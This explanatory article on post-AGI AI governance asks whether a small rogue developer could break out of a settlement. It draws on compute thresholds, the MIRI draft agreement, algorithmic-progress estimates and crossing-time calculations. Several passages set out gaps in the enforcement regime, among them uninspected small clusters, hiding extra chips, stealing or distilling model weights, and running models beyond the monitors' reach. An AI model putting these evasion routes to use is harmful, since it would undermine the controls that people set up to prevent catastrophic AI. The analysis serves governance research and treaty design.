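# Could a Small Actor Build Dangerous AI Outside a Post-AGI Governance Settlement?

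## What is a post-AGI settlement, and what would breaking out of it involve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs at human level across all kinds of cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence means one that is substantially better than people at all of it. Several companies are trying to build both, and if they succeed, somebody will have to decide who may build and run such systems. A post-AGI settlement is a lasting arrangement that sets those rules. The major powers might agree to it by treaty, or one power might impose it because nobody else is strong enough to refuse.

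Rival states are the obvious threat to such an arrangement, but smaller actors may come to matter too. Training a leading model now takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which governments can find and inspect. But researchers keep raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation yields, so the same capability requires fewer and fewer chips. A small laboratory, a wealthy individual or a political faction might eventually be able to do what only the largest companies can do today. A rogue developer is anyone who trains a system that the settlement forbids, whether in a country that never joined or in secret inside one that did. A breakout occurs when a rogue developer finishes a dangerous system before the settlement can stop them.

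### Which systems count as dangerous

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines an AI system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause a catastrophe directly, if it can substantially help someone build a system that can, or if a developer could modify it to do either. This definition includes systems far less capable than a superintelligence that could kill everyone.

The helpers are on the list because a model that automates AI research might be harmless itself and still lead to a harmful successor. Companies also have strong reasons to build such a model, and Barnett points out that its danger is less apparent than that of a system that designs weapons, for example. But so wide a definition has unclear limits. Barnett admits that nobody can yet measure whether a particular model is good enough at research to lead to a harmful successor, and the phrase "could be modified" could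 apply to many models.

### Three forms a settlement could take

Under one form of settlement, a coalition of states caps the size of training runs for everyone, including its own members. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition and gives each a veto. Since nobody under such a settlement is supposed to have the dangerous system, a rogue developer who succeeded in building it would be the only one to have it.

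A settlement could instead reserve development to a single authority. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, and a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. The authority could also be a single state that got ahead in AI, held its rivals back and now polices them with the help of its own AI. In either case, the authority is exempt from a limit that binds everyone else, which is hard to justify. Outsiders will ask why it may build systems considered too dangerous for them, and if the danger is slight, they will want to build such systems themselves. The exemption also means that the forbidden system exists somewhere, so a rogue developer might steal a copy instead of building one.

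The remaining form is a plural order, in which many developers hold advanced AI and everyone relies on defences, such as hardened computer networks and protection against engineered diseases, to keep any single misuse from being fatal. This form has fewer restrictions to break out of, so a breakout would mean building something the defences cannot withstand. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen sooner or later. They argue that even if defenders eventually win in software, attackers may have a window before critical systems are hardened, and that defence against some technologies, such as biological weapons, may never become practical. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology will emerge. They support this with examples but do not estimate the odds, so they are unlikely to persuade a reader who expects defensive tools to arrive first.

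### How the rules count computation

Proposals for a cap measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Hardware speed would then be the car's speed. The H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware speed equal to that of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

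Training happens once per model and sets its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model is called inference. Across millions of users, inference can consume far more computation than training did, but each copy needs little hardware. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

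That contrast is one reason to place the legal limit on training, in the form of a compute threshold. Another is that developers learn what a system can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain, so limiting capabilities directly, which drafters would prefer, could come too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* makes this the central argument. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and inspectors with access to the chips can check the figure. Large runs are also expensive, so a threshold can exempt hobbyists and most university groups.

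However, training compute is a loose proxy for danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that techniques developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Specialised models in biology or chemistry may be hazardous at a scale far below any proposed limit. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require. MIRI acknowledges this and describes its own threshold as a gamble that existing algorithms and data cannot produce a superintelligence with less compute.

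### A worked model: the MIRI agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit code, data and a compute estimate in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, on site, after checking that it uses only techniques from an approved list. The coalition's technical body can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train models without approval. The text presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so prosecutors need not prove motive.

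The agreement has a separate rule for models that predate it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have weights that anyone can download. The agreement would not try to recall these models, but it would limit their further training to 10^23 FLOP so that nobody could alter them very much.

The agreement also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or on one fast network, to move into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners must register their clusters, and states have 120 days to complete the move. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

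The hardware rule supports the training rule because the largest cluster allowed to go uninspected, sixteen H100s, is too slow to be of much use for a forbidden run. It performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and MIRI calculates that 10^24 takes 730 days. That assumes the chips work at their full rated speed without a break. At half that speed, the 10^24 run would take four years. This argument holds only if dangerous systems need 10^24 FLOP or more.

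The limit on further training of existing models is easier to exceed. An owner using the same sixteen chips would pass that limit of 10^23 in about 73 days. MIRI also doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips, so an owner might be able to double or triple that number without being noticed.

A breakout succeeds if the rogue developer can gather chips and finish the training run before the settlement's enforcers notice and stop it. In the MIRI draft, enforcement can mean sanctions and, as a last resort, a cyber or military strike on the facility. More hidden chips or a better algorithm would shorten the time the developer needs. Scher and colleagues consider a harsher version of their plan in which states scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas under the milder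 plan it could start with the chips it has. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips running, despite the shorter warning time, so that people could go on benefiting from existing AI.

Other proposals vary in the limits they set. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts from a ban at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for a hard cap on training and a speed limit on inference, and its appendix, *Example implementation of a gate closure*, gives the numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) designs the mechanisms for a pause and mentions 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite.

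| Proposal | Training compute | Effect at that level | Rule for hardware or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with monitoring from 10^22 | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents move to monitored sites |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP at first | Ban, with regulation from 10^21 | States report large concentrations of advanced hardware |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Closer scrutiny | 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, as an example |
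| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP, as an example | Ban | 10^20 FLOP per second for inference |

The highest bans start at a thousand times as much computation as the lowest. The sixteen-chip cluster that needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP would need two thousand to reach 10^27. The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Limits this high affect only the owners of enormous facilities, so enforcing them is much less intrusive. Aguirre wants above all to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still get through. MIRI deliberately set its limit below the leading models of 2025, at a level where a run cost around a million dollars, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Because of that buffer, the lower figure is preferable if the worry is a small actor some years from now. Both sides expect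 to revise the number. Miotti's plan includes a yearly conference to review the ban, on the stated assumption that dangerous systems will need less and less computation.

### What changes once AGI exists

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to halt development before superintelligence. It is meant to take effect before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, not to govern a world that already has one. Their thresholds are a useful benchmark for a post-AGI settlement, but such a settlement would start from a worse position. As they note, once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which is more invasive.

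Deleting the model would not settle the matter between rivals, explains Barnett, who also helped draft the agreement, because a government that deleted every copy it held would still have no means of proving it. Developers spread a model's weights over many chips during training and save numerous intermediate versions, so copies exist before anyone decides to delete the model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a developer could extract a copy much more easily than an outside thief could.

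This argument applies to present techniques, and someone may yet invent a way to verify deletion. The problem is also more serious for some settlements than for others. Rivals in a coalition would have to prove to each other that they had deleted their systems, while a single dominant authority would have nobody to convince, though it would still have to worry about copies moved elsewhere before it took charge. A treaty like Miotti's would face the problem immediately, because it bans possessing systems above the threshold as well as developing them.

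If deletion fails, monitors have to watch the chips that could run the model. Barnett writes that inspectors could either look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. Both methods require control over much smaller clusters than a training cap does. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model would fit on a cluster too small to be monitored. In that case, the sixteen-chip allowance, though sensible for a ban on training, would let someone run a stolen model undisturbed. If a developer published the weights, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running them. Aguirre adds that a system's existence matters because, once people have spent heavily on building it, the pressure to use it and the temptation to leak or steal it are enormous.

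After AGI, a rogue developer could steal a dangerous model and run it, or take a nearly dangerous model and train it further, which takes far less compute than starting over. They could also use a capable research model to improve the algorithms, so that the next training run needs fewer chips. This would undermine the MIRI plan's restrictions on research, because inspectors can interview a few thousand human specialists but not copies of a model on hardware they haven't found. Finally, the developer could train a model from scratch, which requires chips, a method and time, but no theft or leak.

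The enforcers would be better equipped too. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement would have only AI from before the halt. A post-AGI settlement, especially one that reserved development to a single authority, could use AI systems of at least human ability for intelligence analysis, inspection and defence. A thief would try to copy those systems first. Their value to the enforcers would depend on how far they stayed ahead of anything a rogue developer could train or steal.

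## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A developer who trains a forbidden system from scratch needs enough chips for the run, and the number needed shrinks every year. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. At 3x a year, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train this year would take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after, which is where the MIRI draft's ban begins.

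At the frontier, the leading companies combine better algorithms with more chips to do things that no model has done before. Followers have an easier task because they know the goal is attainable, can often read how somebody else reached it, and can train on the output of the model they want to match. Differences in their rate of progress compound. Over five years, a rate of 2x a year cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 32, while 10x a year cuts it by a factor of 100,000. Researchers have published estimates at both rates.

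### Two ways of measuring it

The direct method starts from a fixed level of performance, usually a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). The researcher finds the models that reached this score with less training compute than any model before them, plots their compute against release date and fits a line. The slope is the rate of catch-up progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example from image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7x less each year.

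This method is easy to follow, but the result depends heavily on which score the researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image test halved every 7.7 months, or about 3x a year. For 88% accuracy, close to the best achieved at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be roughly 250,000x a year.

When there are few models to compare, one unusual pair can determine the estimated rate of decline. A 2026 review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. But the difference between the two models may only mean that Grok 4's developer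 used far more compute than the result required.

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues gathered about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of data. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each weight and each piece of data counts for more each year, at a steady rate of growth. The fit separates the improvement due to size and data from the improvement that only the date explains, which they count as algorithmic progress.

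A statistical model uses all the data, so one odd release affects the estimate less. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate the model's equation is. The model also cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The 2024 paper estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually quote this as 3x a year. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

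That rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues observed no gain that large between any two models in their data, and they warn against taking the figure literally. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, after which it is no longer useful for comparing them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because many models were tested on several of the benchmarks, the scale can be used to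 compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common. The paper then relates capability to training compute in several ways, and its central estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 6x to 20x a year.

Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI agreement, published a higher range in December 2025. He applied the direct method to models released between 2023 and 2025, fitting a separate line for each capability level. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was close to 60x. The slope for one level was 30,000x. Scher treated these figures with caution and forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

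The Epoch AI review compares these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This figure is meant to cover all training, including post-training. It is one author's opinion, and he says it might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3x (1.5x to 64x on updated data) |
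| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model, main version | 6x (2x to 50x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model, alternative version | 20x (7x to 40x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | Direct | 10x (2x to 400x) |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | Direct | 16x median, about 60x weighted average |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training | Judgement | 10x (2x to 50x) |

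### How far to trust the numbers

The review makes a fair point that several methods would be unlikely to agree on rapid progress by coincidence, but the estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch's researchers helped write both Ho papers, and Scher took most of his compute figures from Epoch's database, so errors in that database could affect several rows of the table at once.

A simpler comparison gives some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute to derive how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and gets a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

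The most serious statistical objection is that the 2024 paper's equation treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that a laboratory decides how much data and compute to use partly by how good its algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation will attribute to data some gains that came from algorithms, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If good algorithms instead let a laboratory use less data, the estimate will be too high.

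Whitfill suspects that the estimate of 3x a year is too high. The scaling-law exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the algorithm the same, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated exponential growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so the low value could overstate the rate by a factor of nine. Correcting for that would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x, or 13% a year.

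Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better algorithms were paired with more data or with less. The Epoch review, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". But a rate of 13% is hard to reconcile with the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, so the objection is a better reason to widen the range than to adopt the lowest figure.

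Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work, which makes progress look faster than it is. The review gives this problem only a little weight, because models carry some of their skill over to new tasks. It matters more for a rogue developer, who needs a system that can do AI research or design a weapon. A small model that matches a large one on exam questions may not match it on those tasks.

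Estimates of progress are probably too low because data on post-training is missing. A single post-training technique can improve a model as much as a severalfold increase in training compute would, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of roughly 10x for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. But companies publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Reasoning models also generate much more text before they answer, so running them takes more compute, which offsets part of the savings in training.

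### Gains that grow with the size of the run

As a remedy, Whitfill suggests running experiments that control the compute or the algorithm. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with small transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

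Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that determines each artificial neuron's output, gave a 1.17x gain, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate gave less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. If their separate effects multiplied, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Even after adding innovations they knew only from other papers, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100x of the 22,000x in the 2024 estimate.

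Much of the rest came from the transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM of equal accuracy at about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This efficiency gain is scale-dependent, meaning it is larger for larger training runs, because the transformer's error falls more steeply than the LSTM's as compute grows. According to their fitted slopes, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

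The other large scale-dependent gain came from a better balance between model size and data. Developers had followed the Kaplan rule, which favoured large models trained on relatively little data. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change reduces the compute needed by nearly 10x at the scale of recent large training runs.

Extending the calculation to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the paper's assumed frontier for 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400x over the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930x, or 2.23x a year.

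The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2025 figure extends the trend more than a millionfold beyond them. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, which are several generations old. A later revision of the paper lowers the total for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. It also reports that making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller gives a total of anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, and that another way of extending the curves gives 17x to 2.16 million x. The yearly rate varies less because the gain compounds over eleven years. The narrower range corresponds to about 1.8x to 2.6x a year.

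Even a reliable yearly rate could mislead, because it depends on using the LSTM as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training a series of modern transformers with more and more compute but no change in design. The series seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. A rogue developer will start with a transformer, so it will already have the gain from replacing the LSTM. Further gains of that size would require another invention like the transformer, and nobody can predict when one will come.

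If one does come, a small actor may get less out of it. The relevant multiplier is the one at the scale of the actor's own run, so a forecast that applies the gain measured on the largest runs to a small cluster will overstate what that cluster can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version of this idea. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms by the training compute, so more of either can make up for a lack of the other. In the extreme version, better algorithms raise capability only until training compute becomes the limit. Beyond that point, a developer would gain nothing from further discoveries without more chips.

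Gundlach and colleagues treat the bias toward large runs as conclusively shown, but their experiments, mostly below 10^18 FLOP, are too small to be conclusive. The headline totals also overstate the handicap for a small actor. The sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves uninspected can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and at such scales an actor already gets most of the transformer's advantage. By the fitted slopes, a run of 10^24 FLOP would get about a sixth of the multiplier of a run of 10^26 FLOP. At a catch-up rate of 3x a year, that sixfold difference amounts to a delay of less than two years.

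### Better data and stronger teachers

Algorithms alone are unlikely to explain the fast estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. The Epoch AI review notes that their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Its author thinks most of the gain comes from better data, though he is not sure the numbers add up.

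Developers used to train models on web pages with little selection. They now spend billions of dollars on data, filtering it heavily, adding text written by other models and tailoring it to the tasks they care about. Better data would help explain why models improved in the year before the review even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain that improvement.

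Controlled comparisons suggest a smaller effect, at least for ordinary web text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which one carefully filtered dataset gave a claimed 10x efficiency gain, while most common web datasets were within 3x of one another. Anyone can copy a dataset once it is public, so a rogue developer would permanently have access to such gains.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, is harder to copy. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of training compute usually include only the small model's share and leave out the teacher's, so much of the apparent saving is compute that another developer has already used.

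Distillation is also limited. Epoch AI notes that it reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but does not make higher capabilities reachable with the same compute. A rogue developer could use the dozens of large open models that Scher and colleagues counted in mid-2025 as teachers for a model that does roughly what they do. For anything beyond that, the developer would need a teacher stronger than the open models.

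Whether such a teacher exists depends on the settlement. Under a treaty that binds everyone, the rogue developer would have to reach the capability first, without a teacher. If a single authority keeps advanced AI for itself but sells access to it, the developer could train a model on the system's answers without stealing its weights.

However, distillation cannot account for all of the progress. According to the review, some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. The exclusion is imperfect because developers often do not disclose how they trained a model.

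### Would the fast rates hold for an isolated developer?

These estimates all describe companies and universities that read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and download each other's models, not a developer cut off from the rest of the field. DeepSeek was working in that environment when it came close to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months and with less compute, and distillation may have helped. A secret project under a settlement would still have everything published before the rules took effect, including the open models and datasets, but it might add to that knowledge slowly.

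The breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough idea of how slowly the compute needed would fall for a team with a fixed number of chips. Of the 6,930x efficiency gain they found between 2012 and 2023, scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700. The other innovations they counted account for the remaining factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, and it took the whole field to find them. This estimate leaves out most improvements in data and post-training, so it is too low as a forecast. But it suggests that such a team would see small yearly gains and, very occasionally, a large jump.

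An isolated team would also struggle to test its ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A laboratory with a huge cluster can test which ones work at large scale, but a team with a few dozen hidden chips would have to risk its main training run on methods it had tried only on much smaller models.

For a follower who can read new research and learn from stronger models, Epoch's 10x a year is a reasonable central figure. Without access to stronger models, about 2x or 3x is easier to defend, since the 2024 statistical estimate and the later experiments both fall in that region. If outside research also became unavailable, because a settlement restricted it or researchers stopped publishing, the rate could drop below 2x. These figures are judgements, and the wide intervals in the table apply to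 them too.

AI systems that can do research would make even these figures uncertain. The Epoch AI review gives about a 15% chance of an improvement of five orders of magnitude in a single year if companies automate AI research. It says a shortage of compute would probably prevent this, but automated researchers might find methods that work well at any scale, or much better training data. A rogue developer with a stolen research model would have few chips to run copies of it and test their ideas, so an improvement this large is more likely to happen in a large authorised laboratory. The rogue developer could still benefit if the method leaked and worked on a small cluster.

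## When would a dangerous training run come within a small actor's reach?

To turn a rate of progress into a date, a forecaster needs two more numbers: the training compute that a dangerous system requires today, and the training compute that a small actor can muster. Call these R and B, and let g be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is R/g^t. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives the crossing time, the number of years until the actor can afford the run:

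T = ln(R/B) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a thousandfold gap takes only three times as long to close as a tenfold gap.

### A worked example

Suppose a rogue developer runs sixteen H100-equivalents, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves uninspected, for two years. Each chip is rated at 990 trillion operations a second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their rated speed, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Suppose also that a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train today. That is a hundred times 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was probably the first model to exceed.

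If the requirement falls by 10x a year, the central rate for a follower who can learn from stronger models, the 2,500-fold gap closes in 3.4 years. At 3x a year, a plausible rate for a follower who cannot, it closes in 7.1 years, and at 1.5x it takes 19 years. If a settlement almost stopped algorithmic progress and held the rate to 1.05x, the gap would take 160 years to close.

The run could start on these dates and would finish two years later. A developer can finish slightly sooner by waiting for improved methods and then training for a shorter time. With a fixed cluster, the run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is about five months at 10x and eleven months at 3x. At 10x, the developer would finish after 4.5 years instead of 5.4.

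The example also assumes that the developer succeeds at the first attempt. If half the compute went on experiments and failed runs, the crossing would come nearly eight months later at 3x and 14 years later at 1.05x. If the developer hid 48 chips instead of 16, it would come a year earlier at 3x and more than 22 years earlier at 1.05x.

The weakest assumption is that g stays constant. If an isolated team's progress comes in rare jumps, the formula gives at best an average.

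### When money is the limit

Some actors can buy as many chips as they can afford, and they also benefit from cheaper hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Hardware price performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into a model's performance. If operations per dollar grow by a factor h each year, the crossing time becomes:

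T = ln(R/B) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

B now stands for the training compute the actor's budget can buy today. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, so h is about 1.41. With the same 2,500-fold gap, the crossing time falls from 3.4 years to 3.0 if algorithms improve 10x a year, from 7.1 to 5.4 at 3x, from 19 to 10 at 1.5x, and from 160 to 20 at 1.05x. When algorithms hardly improve, cheaper chips close nearly all of the gap, so a settlement that restricted research but not the chip market would gain much less time than the first formula gives.

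Past training costs fit these figures fairly well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8x a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2x a year. Both rates combine gains in hardware and algorithms. The formula's combined rate is 4.2x a year, with g at 3x and h at 1.41x.

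A developer trying to stay below a limit stated in H100-equivalents gains nothing when chips get cheaper, because the limit counts a new chip by its speed. A settlement that controlled the chip factories could also keep prices high, and a buyer on the black market would pay more still.

### The unknown requirement

The 10^27 FLOP in the example is an assumption. Nobody knows the true value of R, and it may differ by many orders of magnitude between kinds of danger. The table shows the crossing time in years for the same sixteen-chip cluster under other assumptions.

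| Compute required today | 10x a year | 3x a year | 1.5x a year | 1.05x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 66 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.4 | 7.1 | 19 | 160 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 5.4 | 11 | 31 | 255 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 7.4 | 16 | 42 | 349 |

Each additional factor of ten in R adds one year if progress is 10x per year and about two years if it is 3x. At 10x, a millionfold error in R moves the date by six years, so a planner can say something useful without knowing R. If progress is slow, the same error moves the date by more than a century.

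Part of the difficulty is that training compute no longer captures everything that makes a model capable. An article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained an existing model to reason through problems by trial and error, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. This training used only about a fifth as much compute as the model's original training.

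A rogue developer who could download the base model would have to run only the second stage. In a case like R1-Zero, that cuts the compute needed by a factor of six, which brings the crossing forward by about nine months at 10x a year and by 20 months at 3x. The developer can also use training text that a stronger model wrote, or connect the finished model to software tools, and the usual count of training compute includes neither. R should therefore mean the compute the developer still has to supply, which depends on what is available to download.

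For specialised systems, R may be very small. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and they warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The sixteen-chip cluster could finish a run of that size in less than five hours, and no plausible limit on training compute would prevent it. However, AlphaFold is not a weapon, and its developers needed expertise and data as well as chips.

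Some harmful uses of AI require no training. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri estimated the computation needed for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. He based each simulated campaign on a real case and broke it into pieces of text, image and audio. He measured how much work each piece took on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Most of the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten V100s, which sell on eBay for a few thousand dollars, provided more computation than the upper estimate for any campaign.

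Lowering the compute limits would not solve this problem, because a limit low enough to stop the fraudsters would also stop laboratories and call centres. Puri ran the same measurements on ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, and each task took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns.

Puri's result concerns the cost of the campaigns, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry them out successfully. The campaigns would also do far less harm than the catastrophes a settlement is meant to prevent. The same paper reports, based on more than 5,000 open models, that the model size needed for a given average score on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but the compute needed for training may not have fallen as much, because developers can make a small model stronger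 by training it on much more data.

### Does the fall have a floor?

If the compute requirement fell 10x a year, a run that takes 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^17 FLOP in ten years, which an H100 could perform in under two minutes. Hardly anyone expects that, so the fall must slow down. If the requirement has a floor, the formula still works for an actor whose compute is above it, but an actor below it could never do the run without more chips.

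The human brain is the usual evidence about what the minimum computing requirement might be, because it achieves general intelligence with a limited amount of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating that amount. One method counts the signals passing between neurons and estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce their effect. Another starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound.

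Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and a single H100 is rated at almost exactly that. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He stressed that the science is far from settled and that the right software might be very hard to create. A computer would also need enough memory, and fast enough access to it. One neuroscientist who simulated a brain could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate them at every step.

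These figures are for running a mind, and training one takes far more compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

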